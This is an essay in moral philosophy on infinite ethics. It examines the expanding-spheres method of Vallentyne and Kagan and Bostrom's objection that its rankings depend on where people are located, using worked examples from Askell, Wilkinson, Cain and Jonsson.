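# The location-dependence problem for expanding-spheres approaches to infinite ethics

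## How does the expanding-spheres method compare infinite worlds?

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely many people, or infinitely many of anything else that matters. Many moral theories rank outcomes by adding up the good and the bad in them. Utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, is the best known, but plenty of other theories also hold that more good is better than less when nothing else is at stake. This adding no longer works in an infinite world, and our own world may well be infinite. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that the data suggest space goes on forever, at least if it has the simplest shape, and that endless space would almost certainly hold infinitely many people.

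*Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory*, a 1997 paper by the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, proposed a way around the breakdown. Their method is to add up the value in a bounded part of each world, let that part grow, and see whether one world's total eventually stays higher than the other's. Philosophers now call views of this kind expansionism. The method gives many of the rankings that common sense expects, but it can make a world's goodness depend on where its good things are, which Bostrom objected to.

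### Why totals fail

Vallentyne and Kagan opened with two worlds in which time has no beginning and no end. Every moment holds 2 units of value in one world and 1 unit in the other. The first world looks better, yet both totals are infinite. Cantor's arithmetic, the standard mathematics of infinite sizes, can't distinguish the totals, because doubling an infinite number gives the same infinite number.

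A location is anything that bears value and can be matched up across worlds, such as a person, a time, a place, or a point in spacetime. Local value is the amount of value at one location. A theory is finitely additive if the value it assigns to any finite set of locations is the sum of their local values. This definition doesn't cover infinitely many locations, and Vallentyne and Kagan wanted to extend the theory to them while still adding up local values.

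Worlds that contain both good and bad things raise a further problem, because an infinite sum of positive and negative terms can depend on the order in which they are added. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, give the series 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, and so on. Its running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, and they rise without limit. If the same values are listed as −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, and so on, the running totals fall without limit. Both lists contain infinitely many 1s, infinitely many −1s and nothing else. If the locations are people, who come in no particular order, neither list is more correct than the other.

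### Comparing worlds without any order

Vallentyne and Kagan developed their answer through a series of principles. Bostrom restates the first three in simplified form, and Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) reproduces the last and strongest from the original paper.

The starting point is called the Basic Idea. If two worlds have exactly the same locations, and the first has more value than the second in every finite set of locations, then the first is better. For an additive theory, this requires the first world to have more value at every location. The principle is enough to rank a world with value 2 at every location above a world with value 1 at every location.

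Even this weak principle has opponents. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero argued in 2000 that only the pattern of value matters. If a row of locations has values … −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 … and each rises by one unit, the result is the same sequence of values, so on their view nothing has improved. Lauwers and Vallentyne answered with a short derivation. Raising one location in a world of 0s to 1 is an improvement, because both sums are finite, 0 and 1. Hamkins and Montero accept that a change cannot make a world worse if no location loses, so raising all the other locations to 1 does not make this world worse. A world of 1s is therefore better than a world of 0s. The last step assumes that only the differences between two worlds affect their ranking, so that adding the same amounts to both changes nothing. Raising every value in the original sequence by one unit produces the same differences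 as going from all 0s to all 1s, so it is an improvement too.

The reasoning here depends mainly on the assumption about differences, and Lauwers and Vallentyne grant that someone could consistently deny it. But it holds in every finite world for anyone who ranks by totals, so it would be awkward for an additive theorist to drop it. It also simplifies the comparison, because we can subtract one world from the other, location by location, and look only at what remains.

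The Basic Idea gives no ranking if even one location is better in the world that is otherwise worse. For example, it cannot rank 2, 2, 2, 2, … against 1, 3, 1, 1, …, because the second world is better at one location and worse everywhere else. The first strengthening, SBI1 (for "strengthened basic idea"), can rank these worlds. Under SBI1, one world is better than another if any finite set of locations can be expanded by finitely many more so that the first world has the higher total, and still has it after any further finite additions. In this example, the first world has the higher total over any finite set of three or more locations, so it is better.

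The original SBI1 also requires the lead to stay at or above some fixed positive amount, k, a clause Bostrom omits for simplicity. The clause matters when values shrink towards zero. Suppose one world has the values −1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and another has 0 everywhere. The world of zeros is ahead in any finite set that includes the −1, but its lead shrinks towards zero as the set grows, because the gains over the whole series add up to exactly 1 and cancel the loss. Without the clause, SBI1 would still rank the world of zeros higher. Lauwers and Vallentyne add a rule that makes the two worlds equally good.

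They also proved that SBI1 is equivalent to a much simpler test, which adds up the first world's gains over the second and, separately, its losses. The first world is better if its losses are finite and its gains are larger, even if the gains are infinite. If both totals are infinite, SBI1 gives no verdict. This is different from judging the worlds equally good, or judging them incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Lauwers and Vallentyne do believe, though, that the worlds in these cases are incomparable if the locations have no natural order.

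### Using the order of time

Cases with both infinite gains and infinite losses are easy to find. Suppose someone is born on day 1 and never dies, and their days are worth either 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The 4-0 life is better on every odd day and the 3-2 life on every even day, so SBI1 does not rank the two lives. Yet the running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 15 for the 3-2 life and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, 12 for the 4-0 life. From day 4 on, the 3-2 life always has the higher total.

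Economists had long compared infinite futures in roughly this way. Frank Ramsey encountered the problem in the 1920s, and in 1965 Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed the "catching-up" rule. Under this rule, one future is at least as good as another if, for any margin, however small, its running total of value eventually stays no more than that margin below the other's. In philosophy, Krister Segerberg found the problem independently in 1976, and Vallentyne proposed a solution in 1993. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the 1997 paper as an abstract generalization of that earlier idea.

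The catching-up rule needs a first day to count from. Suppose the person has always existed, so that the pattern runs back forever as well as forward. On any given day an infinite amount of well-being already lies in the past, whichever life it is, and "the total so far" is no use. What can still be compared is an unbroken stretch of days. Subtracting the 4-0 life from the 3-2 life leaves daily differences of −1, +2, −1, +2, and so on in both directions. The lead of the 3-2 life over a stretch depends only on how long the stretch is and on which kind of day it begins:

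| Days in the stretch | Lead if it begins on a −1 day | Lead if it begins on a +2 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | +2 |
| 5 | +1 | +4 |
| 6 | +3 | +3 |
| 7 | +2 | +5 |

The 4-0 life can have the higher total over a single day, and the two lives can tie over three days. Over any stretch of four or more days, wherever it falls, the 3-2 life has the higher total. In the long run its lead grows by half a unit a day, because the 3-2 life averages 2.5 units a day and the 4-0 life averages 2.

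SBI2 turns this into a principle. The first world is better if every bounded region of locations lies within a larger one where the first world is ahead, and the first world is also ahead in every bounded region containing that larger one. Replacing SBI1's "finite set" with "bounded region" makes a large difference. Under SBI1, someone could wipe out any lead by adding only −1 days to a set and skipping the days in between. A region of time has no gaps, so it must include the +2 day before it reaches the next −1 day.

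### Growing evenly in space

In more than one dimension, a connected region can again be extended to take in mostly locations that favor one world. For example, two worlds might differ across an endless plane of squares, with the first world ahead by 2 in every square of one row, behind by 1 in every square of the next, and so on in alternation. On average, the first world is ahead by half a unit per square. But any region, however large, can be extended by a strip one square wide along a row of −1s until the first world's lead is gone. The extended region is still connected and bounded, so SBI2 does not rank the two worlds.

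SBI3 rules out the arms by counting only uniform expansions, in which a region grows by "a band of constant width" on every side. It otherwise keeps the structure of SBI2, so the first world is better if every bounded starting region has a uniform expansion that puts that world ahead, and all further uniform expansions keep it ahead. On the striped plane, a region that grows evenly takes in the two kinds of row at nearly the same rate. Any imbalance comes from the edge of the region, which grows far more slowly than the area, so the first world eventually takes a permanent lead.

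Vallentyne and Kagan let the starting region have any shape, with spheres as a special case. Wilkinson starts each expansion from a single point, so every stage is a circle in a plane, a sphere in ordinary space, or a hypersphere (the four-dimensional counterpart) in spacetime. He considers this restriction an improvement without a drawback, because fewer starting regions have to give the same result, so more pairs of worlds get a ranking, and he can find no pair that it ranks wrongly. His principle also differs from SBI3 in other ways, mostly to suit it to physical space and time.

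He illustrates the procedure with a line of people spread out through time. In one world every second person is harmed, in the other every fifth, and a person counts 1 if unharmed and 0 if harmed. He draws a small circle around a chosen point and steadily widens it, keeping a running total for each world. Once the circle contains a hundred neighbouring people, the totals are 50 and 80. Moving the starting point along the line or off to one side changes the early totals, but past some radius the world where every fifth person is harmed always has the higher total. The result has to hold from every starting point, so nobody can change it by choosing a different centre.

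None of these principles ranks every pair of worlds. They apply only where both worlds have the same locations, and as Vallentyne and Kagan stated them, they give conditions for "better" but none for "equally good". The order of the locations can also prevent a ranking. Bostrom describes a row of locations that has a beginning and an end but infinitely many members in between. The first world has 2s extending from the front and 1s extending from the back. The second has 1s throughout, except for a single 2 near the back. The first world has more value at infinitely many locations and less at only one, yet SBI2 does not rank the pair, because no bounded region can stretch from that one location to the front. SBI1 does rank them, because it ignores order and weighs infinite gains against a loss of one unit. A defender of the method therefore has reason to keep SBI1 alongside its stronger successors.

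### Which locations have an order of their own

SBI2 and SBI3 need locations to be arranged so that regions are meaningful. Vallentyne and Kagan required the locations to have an "essential natural order", one that belongs to the locations themselves, as earlier and later belong to times. They thought that times and places arguably have such an order, but that people and states of nature do not. States of nature are the alternative ways an uncertain matter might turn out, such as a coin landing heads or tails.

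The method depends heavily on this notion, but Bostrom complains that the 1997 paper never clearly defines it. He adds that the method really draws on a metric, a measure of how far apart locations are. That must be right for SBI3, because the order of places along a line does not determine how wide a band is. It is clearer what the word "essential" is meant to exclude. People can be ordered by height, or alphabetically by name, and Wilkinson notes that one could run expansions over those orderings too, starting from Xavier and widening the interval to include Xander and Xena. But an alphabetical order is imposed on people from outside. It would also be useless in an infinite universe, where infinitely many people are called Xavier and the sums are infinite or undefined from the first step.

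Vallentyne and Kagan did not say which locations are basic, meaning the ones whose values a moral theory should add up. The choice can reverse a ranking. Lauwers and Vallentyne, citing a 1995 example from James Cain, observe that one infinite world can be better than another for every person and worse at every moment. They consider people the most natural choice for a moral theory, but Vallentyne and Kagan held that people have no natural order. If people are the right choice, SBI2 and SBI3 do not apply, and only the Basic Idea and SBI1 can rank worlds by how people fare.

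## Where does the ranking depend on position, and what did Bostrom object to?

Bostrom's first objection is that SBI2 needs locations with a natural order. In most theories that add up value, the locations are people or things that belong to people, such as their experiences, their lives or the satisfaction of their preferences, and it isn't clear that any of these has a natural order.

People exist at particular places and times, but Bostrom argues that this alone doesn't justify ordering them by position. If people are the bearers of value, ordering them this way makes their position affect how good the world is, which is a further moral claim that needs its own defense. He thinks utilitarians have particular reason to resist this claim, because their tradition counts everybody for one, whatever their skin color, social standing or place of birth.

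This passage contains two objections. The structural objection is that people have no order, so SBI2 cannot be applied to them. The moral objection is that an order among people, even if there is one, should not affect which world is better. Constructing a suitable order could answer the structural objection, but it would not weaken the moral one.

### What an order of people would have to include

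The structural objection is hard to assess without a definition of "natural order", and Bostrom complained that Vallentyne and Kagan never clearly gave one. *Value without Absolute Convergence* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2011) supplies much of what was missing. Times have a natural distance as well as a natural order, because there are facts about how far apart they are. A set of times is bounded if there is a finite limit to the distance between its members. To count as bounded, it must also have no gaps, because nobody can live through Monday and Wednesday without living through Tuesday. People have no natural order or distance, so a bounded set of people is just a finite set, and no way of enlarging it has priority over any other.

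Lauwers and Vallentyne show how much can depend on distance with the example of someone who has always been alive and always will be. Each day up to now is worth −1, and each later day is worth 2. If only the order of days matters, a stretch of days may grow by three days into the past for every day into the future, and its total then falls by 1 at each step. If it must grow equally far in both directions, its total eventually rises by 1 at each step. Lauwers and Vallentyne allow only even growth and judge the life infinitely good, though they call this verdict highly controversial and don't defend it. So a theory that takes its order of people from spacetime will often have to use distances too. It would then hold that how far apart people live can affect how good the world is.

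### Hotel Hilbert

Bostrom illustrates the moral objection with Hotel Hilbert, a hotel with infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. Every guest has a welfare of 1 or 0. He treats the rooms as the locations and the room numbers as their natural order so that SBI2 can be applied.

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
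| Second world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

SBI2 ranks the first world higher, which seems reasonable because two in three rooms there have a happy guest, compared with one in three in the second world. But both worlds contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so the guests can turn the second world into the first by changing rooms. The happy guests in rooms 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 move to rooms 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and so on. The unhappy guests in rooms 2, 3, 5 and 6 move to rooms 3, 6, 9 and 12, and so on. The same guests still fill every room, one to a room, and everyone is as happy as before. Yet according to SBI2 the world has improved. Bostrom points out that this contradicts classical utilitarianism, along with any other theory on which a world can't get better unless it gets better for someone.

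However, the ranking in this example doesn't depend on the order of the rooms. The bottom row of the table has no losses and infinitely many gains, so SBI1, which uses no order, also ranks the first world higher. In any finite set of rooms that includes room 2, the first world leads by at least 1, and the lead never shrinks as the set grows. Bostrom lists Hotel Hilbert among the cases that SBI1 cannot handle, but this is a mistake if the locations are rooms.

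Comparing the two worlds room by room and comparing them person by person can give different results. The rows of numbers don't show who is in which room. If every guest has the same room in both worlds, the guests in rooms 2, 5, 8 and so on are happier in the first world and nobody is less happy, so the first world is better on both comparisons. If the guests have changed rooms as Bostrom describes, each has the same welfare in both worlds. The worlds are then tied when compared person by person, but the first is still better when they are compared room by room.

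Vallentyne (2001) gives an even simpler example in *Infinity in ethics*. The values at successive times are 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Moving every 0 two places later, the first 1 one place earlier, and every other 1 two places earlier gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which contains the same values but is better at the first time and equal at every other. Anyone who thinks that raising the value at one time without lowering it at any other is an improvement must therefore deny that rearranging values is always neutral. Vallentyne concludes that a finitely additive theory can't include both principles.

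Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) describe the reverse case, a soccer team with infinitely many players whose talent levels are … −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 …. Each player improves by one unit and then takes over the role of the player who used to be one unit better. Every player is now more talented, but the talent in each role is unchanged. They agree that this team is no better than before, because a team's quality depends on the talent in each role. In moral theory, however, they think people are the natural thing to count. If they are right, moving guests between rooms achieves nothing.

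Bostrom suggests that a theorist could retreat to SBI1, whose rankings he says stay the same under any rearrangement of the values. That is true if both worlds are rearranged in the same way, but in Hotel Hilbert only one world is rearranged, and two worlds that were tied are then ranked one above the other. SBI1 therefore avoids the moral objection only if the theory also counts people instead of places.

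### The same people in different seats

To isolate the effect of order, we need a case in which nobody changes places between the two worlds. The following example does not come from Bostrom. Worlds A and B contain the same people. Infinitely many of them have a welfare of 0 in A and 1 in B, so the difference (A minus B) is −1. Infinitely many others have 2 in A and 0 in B, a difference of +2. They all sit in an endless row of numbered seats, each in the same seat in both worlds. Comparing the worlds seat by seat therefore gives the same differences as comparing them person by person.

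People from the two groups could sit alternately, or three people at −1 could sit before each person at +2. Both groups are infinite, so either arrangement can seat everyone. The table shows A's running lead over B.

| Seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Three to one | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −3 |

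In the alternating row, A is ahead over any stretch of four or more seats, just as the 3-2 life was ahead of the 4-0 life over four or more days. In the other row, B is ahead over any stretch of ten or more. SBI2 therefore ranks A above B in the alternating row and B above A in the other, even though each person's welfare in A and in B is the same under both seating plans. SBI1 gives no ranking under either plan, because the gains and the losses are both infinite.

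The problem remains even if the differences shrink towards zero, as in the series 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, which Lauwers and Vallentyne discuss. Added in that order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If two positive terms come before each negative one, they sum to about 1.04. Bernhard Riemann proved that some order of these terms will produce any given total, including an infinite one. If the terms were the differences between two worlds for each person, rearranging the people could give either world a lead of any size. If they were the values of successive days, the days would fix the order, and Lauwers and Vallentyne would accept the resulting total.

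Bostrom doesn't think this sensitivity to position is necessarily fatal to the theory. He writes that infinities are notoriously counterintuitive, and that it might be a "relatively minor concession" to let the pattern of goods and bads matter in some infinite cases. The theory could still hold that no person has a higher status than another and that it makes no difference which person has which life, and it could still rank finite worlds by their totals.

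The arithmetic partly supports this suggestion. If nobody changes places between two worlds, the order of the people can affect the verdict only when the gains and the losses are both infinite. If either is finite, the overall gain or loss is the same in every order. Moving finitely many people along the row also makes no difference to SBI2, because every sufficiently long stretch around them includes all their old and new positions. But in the remaining cases, position can decide the entire ranking, as it does for A and B, so these limits do little to satisfy a utilitarian who thinks position has no moral importance at all.

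Comparing averages instead of running totals would not remove the dependence. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) examines a proposal by Luc Van Liedekerke and Luc Lauwers that uses the density of each welfare level. Density is the share of locations at that level as the row gets longer. It does not change if the distance people move becomes negligible compared with how far along the row they are. In Vallentyne's example no value moves more than two places, so the density of 1s stays at one half. But in Hotel Hilbert the guests must move farther and farther, and the density of happy guests rises from one third to two thirds. Density also stays the same when an improvement reaches only finitely many people. Askell concludes that such measures are useful only if the locations have a privileged order, which she thinks people lack.

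### Rows that bounded regions cannot cross

Bostrom's second complaint is that SBI2 leaves many pairs of worlds unranked even if we allow position to matter. His example is a row with a beginning, an end and infinitely many places in between. The places are ordered 1, 2, 3, … followed by a second copy running backwards, …, 3, 2, 1, which mathematicians call ω + ω\*. SBI2 does not rank his pair of worlds but SBI1 does, so the example as he gives it is not a problem for anyone who accepts both principles.

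Suppose we change the example slightly, so that the differences in the front part alternate +2, −1, +2, −1, …, and the back part has a single −1 and no other differences. SBI1 doesn't rank the worlds, because the gains and losses are now both infinite. SBI2 doesn't rank them either, because it requires the same result from every starting region. A region that starts around the −1 at the back can never reach the front, so the first world stays one unit behind however far the region grows. If the region starts at the front, the first world gains a lasting lead, and the region never reaches the back. Yet the first world seems clearly better, since its lead in the front part grows without limit and it loses only one unit at the back. Even without that loss, SBI2 wouldn't rank the worlds, because a region starting at the back would always show a tie.

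One could add a rule that ranks the two parts separately and then combines the results. Bostrom anticipates this kind of repair, noting that supporters of the method could add a clause whenever a new case turns up and blame the limits of human thought if they never completed the list. He also mentions that a world might contain many ordered parts with no order among them, such as separate universes with no common background space. If infinitely many of those universes were better and infinitely many were worse, combining the results would raise the original problem again, with universes in place of people.

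Some gaps in the ranking appear even when the locations form a single endless row numbered from 1. Askell compares 1, 3, 0, 1, 3, 0, … with 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2, …. The first world's running total minus the second's is −1, 2, 0, −1, 2, 0, …, so neither world stays ahead. This seems less damaging than the case with two parts, because both rows average 4/3 per location and it is hard to feel sure that either is better.

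Bostrom's third objection is that even a complete ranking would not measure how much better one world is than another, so nobody could use it to calculate the expected value of an act whose outcome is uncertain.

### The choice Bostrom leaves

A theorist who counts people and gives no weight to their positions can fall back on SBI1. But SBI1 can't rank any pair of worlds with both infinite gains and infinite losses, and Bostrom concludes that it doesn't resolve the paralysis that infinite worlds cause in ethics.

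Lauwers and Vallentyne accept this drawback and argue that no better principle could fill the gap when people have no order. Their argument uses transfers of value from someone with a positive difference to someone with a negative one, without moving either difference past zero. They propose that if one world is better than another, it remains better after any number of these transfers, even infinitely many.

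This applies to worlds A and B with the seats removed. Suppose A is better than B, and each person at +2 gives one unit to each of two people at −1. Both groups are infinite, so the transfers can reach everyone and reduce every difference to 0. A would then still be better than B even though each person has the same welfare in both, which is impossible. The reverse argument shows that B isn't better than A. They can't be equally good either, because making one person in A a unit better off would then make A better than B, and transfers could again remove every difference. A and B must therefore be incomparable.

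Lauwers and Vallentyne call the transfer principle plausible but don't defend it, and they apply it only to locations without a natural order. A supporter of SBI2 would reject it for people in the alternating row. Getting two people at −1 for every person at +2 would require moving value farther and farther along the row, and under SBI2, moving value over unlimited distances can change which world is better.

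The alternative is to give position moral weight. Wilkinson does this because he thinks a theory cannot hold both that a world gets better when every region of spacetime improves and that it gets better when every person's life improves.

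## Should it matter where people are?

Philosophers disagree about Bostrom's moral objection. Askell ranks worlds by how people fare and accepts that this makes most infinite worlds incomparable. Wilkinson finds so much incomparability unacceptable and lets people's locations count to avoid it. Much of the dispute goes back to an example that James Cain published in 1995.

### Cain's sphere of suffering

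Cain imagines an infinite universe of immortal people who never move, with only finitely many in any finite volume. A sphere one foot across appears, and its diameter grows by a foot a year forever. Everyone inside suffers at a fixed level, and everyone outside is happy at a fixed level. In the alternative world, the people inside are happy and the people outside suffer.

At any moment the sphere contains only finitely many people, so in the first world finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, while in the second world the numbers are reversed. Anyone who compares the worlds moment by moment will prefer the first. But the sphere eventually reaches everybody, so the first world is worse for every person. Each person there is happy for a finite time and then suffers forever, while each person in the second world suffers for a finite time and is then happy forever.

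The conflict also arises when lives are finite. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, describes a world where one person is born in each period and lives for two periods, a bad one followed by a good one. The first person's periods are worth −2 and 4, the second's −8 and 16, the third's −32 and 64, and so on. Every life is worth living, with totals of 2, 8, 32 and so on. But the totals for the successive periods are −2, −4, −16 and so on, because each newborn's bad period outweighs the older person's good one. Compared with a world where everyone's welfare is always 0, this world is better for every person and worse in every period.

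These examples count against adding up value separately at each time. Expansionism over both space and time yields no verdict on Cain's sphere. As Askell explains, the result depends on how fast the regions grow in space compared with time. For example, people might be spaced one foot apart along a line, with the suffering spreading a foot a year in both directions. If a region grows by two feet on each side for every year it adds, people are happy in about three quarters of the years of life it contains. If it grows by one foot on each side for every two years it adds, the share is about one quarter.

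Askell uses a different case to show that expansionism conflicts directly with Pareto over persons. Four people live on each of infinitely many islands in an endless sea. In a world called Balmy, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable. In another world, Blustery, only one person on each island is happy. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher. But the same people live in both worlds, and everyone who is happy in Balmy is also happy in Blustery, along with infinitely many people who are miserable in Balmy. Pareto over persons therefore ranks Blustery higher.

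A similar construction works for any world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. Suppose every second place where someone is happy becomes a place where someone is miserable, and one miserable person becomes happy. There are still infinitely many people and places of each kind, so we can match the happy people to the happy places and the miserable people to the miserable ones. Some places have become worse and none better, so Pareto over positions ranks the new world lower. One person has gained and nobody has lost, so Pareto over persons ranks it higher. No theory can accept both principles if people could have been in different places.

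### The case for counting people

Askell considers the islands example a convincing refutation of expansionism. She writes that "ethics is concerned with the wellbeing of people," and not particularly with how that wellbeing is spread across spacetime.

She also objects that expansionism can favor crowding. Suppose people with a welfare of 1 live a meter apart along an endless line. If we spread them out to ten meters apart and raise each person's welfare to 5, everyone is much better off. But any long stretch of the line now contains only half as much welfare as before, so expansionism ranks the new world lower.

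Using the average welfare in each region instead of the total doesn't solve the problem. Askell imagines an endless checkerboard with one person at welfare level 2 and one at level 1 on every square. If the people at level 1 spread out until there is one for every four squares, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.8, though nobody's welfare has changed.

Askell suspects that a world with more densely packed happiness seems better because we imagine being someone in each world and think we would have a better chance of being happy in the denser one. This assumes that we can infer our chance of being happy from how closely happy people are spaced. But if the same people live in both worlds, everyone who is happy in the denser world might also be happy in the sparser one, along with infinitely many others. Blustery compares with Balmy in this way, so anyone who knew this would rather take their chances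 in Blustery.

One could reply that persons don't have this kind of importance. Derek Parfit argued that we should care more about the quality of experiences and less about whose experiences they are. That would weaken the case for Pareto over persons, but it gives no obvious support to expansionism, because it is just as hard to see why moving an experience should change its value. Counting only experiences also creates a problem. Askell compares a world where infinitely many people live for one good day each with a world where the same people live for 100,000 good days each. Both worlds contain infinitely many good days, so we cannot distinguish them by counting only the good days.

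### What it costs to ignore position

Lauwers and Vallentyne examine which worlds an additive theory can rank without using an order on locations. They prove that SBI1, together with their rule for equally good worlds, gives the same rankings as a cautious version of the catching-up rule, which ranks one world at least as high as another only if the first passes the catching-up test under every numbering of the locations. They also prove that their basic principles don't determine how to rank the pairs that SBI1 doesn't rank, those with infinite gains and infinite losses. For any such pair, they construct two complete rankings that satisfy all the principles but put the two worlds in opposite orders.

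Such pairs are probably typical. Askell imagines two people who each toss a fair coin forever, where a player wins a round by getting heads when the other gets tails. It would be astonishing if either player won only finitely many rounds. Similarly, when we compare two infinite worlds, we should usually expect infinitely many people to be better off in each than in the other.

Askell argues that no further principle can rank these pairs if we accept Pareto over persons and a few other assumptions. Wilkinson adapts her proof in an example called Firing Line to show what we give up by accepting Pareto over persons. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and someone must choose whether every second person or every fifth person dies. The survivors will all have equally pleasant lives.

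The argument makes three assumptions besides Pareto over persons:

- "At least as good as" is transitive, so if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- Rankings ignore who is who. If people trade places in the same way in both worlds, the ranking of the two worlds stays the same.
- The same people could have stood elsewhere in the line.

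Call the two worlds Second and Fifth, after the people who die. Some people die only in Second, such as those in places 2, 4, 6 and 8, and others die only in Fifth, such as those in places 5, 15 and 25. Now let these two groups trade places, except that person 5 stays put. Both groups are infinite, so there is a place for everyone. New Second and New Fifth are the worlds in which every second or every fifth person in the rearranged line dies. (The rearrangement that Wilkinson prints contains a slip, because person 2 dies in his version of New Second but survives in Fifth. The one used here avoids this.)

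In the table, 1 means that a person survives and 0 that they die.

| Original place | Second | Fifth | New Second | New Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15, 25, 35 … | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 20, 30 … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Fifth is at least as good as Second. Then New Fifth must be at least as good as New Second, because people have traded places in the same way in both. But New Second is better than Fifth, since person 5 survives only in New Second and everyone else fares the same in both. For the same reason, Second is better than New Fifth. So Fifth is at least as good as Second, which is better than New Fifth, which is at least as good as New Second, which is better than Fifth. Fifth would then be better than itself, so Fifth is not at least as good as Second.

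Now suppose that Second is at least as good as Fifth. This time, person 5 moves with the rest of their group and person 2 stays in place. Person 2 survives in Fifth and New Fifth but dies in Second and New Second, and this is again the only difference in each comparison across the two lines. Fifth is therefore better than New Second, and New Fifth is better than Second, which leads to a circle in the other direction. Neither Second nor Fifth is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable. The argument works equally well for a choice between every second person and every ninety-ninth. It also doesn't rely on the principle about transfers that Lauwers and Vallentyne used to reach a similar conclusion.

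Askell's original proof rules out the compromise of using Pareto over persons when two worlds contain the same people and expansionism when they don't. Her worlds Clement and Stormy have the same patterns of happiness as Balmy and Blustery but no people in common. She adds two more worlds, one with Stormy's people in the Clement pattern and one with Clement's people in the Stormy pattern. She arranges the worlds so that, within each population, some people are better off in the Stormy pattern and nobody is worse off. If Clement were at least as good as Stormy, a circle like the one in Firing Line would follow.

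The other assumptions are hard to give up. If rankings took people's identities into account, the order of two worlds could depend on whether Barack Obama or an exact duplicate of him occupied a certain role. Parfit held that people could not have been conceived at very different times from when they were. That would rule out some rearrangements, but not the one in Firing Line, where people only have to stand somewhere else.

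Askell's examples show that the problem affects much of ordinary ethics. In one, someone can cure fifty sick people or leave them sick. Curing them changes which children they have and eventually who lives throughout an infinite future. Either way, infinitely many future people will be well off and infinitely many will not. On Askell's assumptions, the two outcomes are incomparable, so the cure doesn't lead to a better world. She argues that such widespread incomparability causes problems even for moral theories that don't judge acts mainly by their outcomes.

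### Does impartiality rule out position?

Wilkinson allows a theory to leave exotic cases unranked, but he thinks it has to rank the outcomes of decisions people really face. He therefore gives up Pareto over persons. To answer the charge that expansionism is partial, he appeals to finite anonymity, the principle that rearranging the values at finitely many locations makes a world neither better nor worse. Expansionism satisfies this principle for positions, because a large enough region contains all the locations involved.

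Infinite anonymity would extend the principle to rearrangements of infinitely many values. Wilkinson rejects it with an example much like Hotel Hilbert. Everyone in the example keeps the same place, but rearranging the values makes infinitely many people better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who accepts either Pareto principle, including Askell, must therefore reject infinite anonymity.

Wilkinson also questions how we should count the people who benefit. Impartiality requires indifference between helping one group and another of the same size, but there are several ways to measure the size of an infinite group. Under cardinality, two groups are the same size if we can pair off their members, so the survivors in Second and Fifth are equally numerous. Under density, the group in Fifth is larger, because four fifths of the people survive there and only half survive in Second. Wilkinson argues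 that impartiality doesn't require us to use cardinality.

This is a good answer to the charge that expansionism gives some people less weight than others. Discounting does give people less weight the farther they are from the decision-maker, and it violates finite anonymity. But Bostrom questioned whether position should affect a world's value at all. Finite anonymity still allows it to, as in the seating example, where the seating plan alone decided which of two worlds was better. Wilkinson admits that it is "a little strange" to measure a group of people by density, because the group's measured size could change if its members moved. Density is a more natural measure for a set of places, and using it to count people already assumes that their positions matter.

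The main argument for counting position is therefore that ignoring it has unacceptable consequences, but counting it also has bad consequences, as Firing Line shows. Expansionism ranks New Fifth above Second because survivors fill four fifths of the places instead of half. But person 5 survives in Second and dies in New Fifth, and everyone else's fate is the same. If more members of person 5's group had stayed where they were, infinitely many people could have been in the same situation. Expansionism can therefore rank one outcome above another even if infinitely many more people die in it and nobody is saved.

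Wilkinson makes some concessions to Pareto over persons. His own theory satisfies it when only finitely many people change position, and he suggests it could also break ties between worlds that are equally good by the standard of positions. But he can't follow it in every case that Pareto over positions leaves open. Both comparisons that produced the circle in Firing Line are such cases, so using Pareto over persons there would make Second and Fifth incomparable again.

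### Matching people by birth

Jonsson looks for a view that counts whole lives without tracking particular individuals. In his simplified model, one person is born at the start of each period in every possible future. He compares whoever is born at a given time in one future with whoever is born at that time in another.

His reason is that our choices affect who will be born. If a society uses up a natural resource, then after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would also have existed if it had conserved the resource. Parfit thought this should make no difference to our moral reasoning. Jonsson takes this to mean that we can treat people born at the same time in different futures as if they were the same person.

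Suppose conservation gives everyone a welfare of 2, and depletion gives the first two people 3 and everyone after them 1. The two futures have no people in common, so SBI1 doesn't rank them if the locations are particular people. If we match people across the futures by time of birth, welfare under depletion is one unit higher in two pairs and one unit lower in infinitely many, so SBI1 ranks conservation higher without any further appeal to order.

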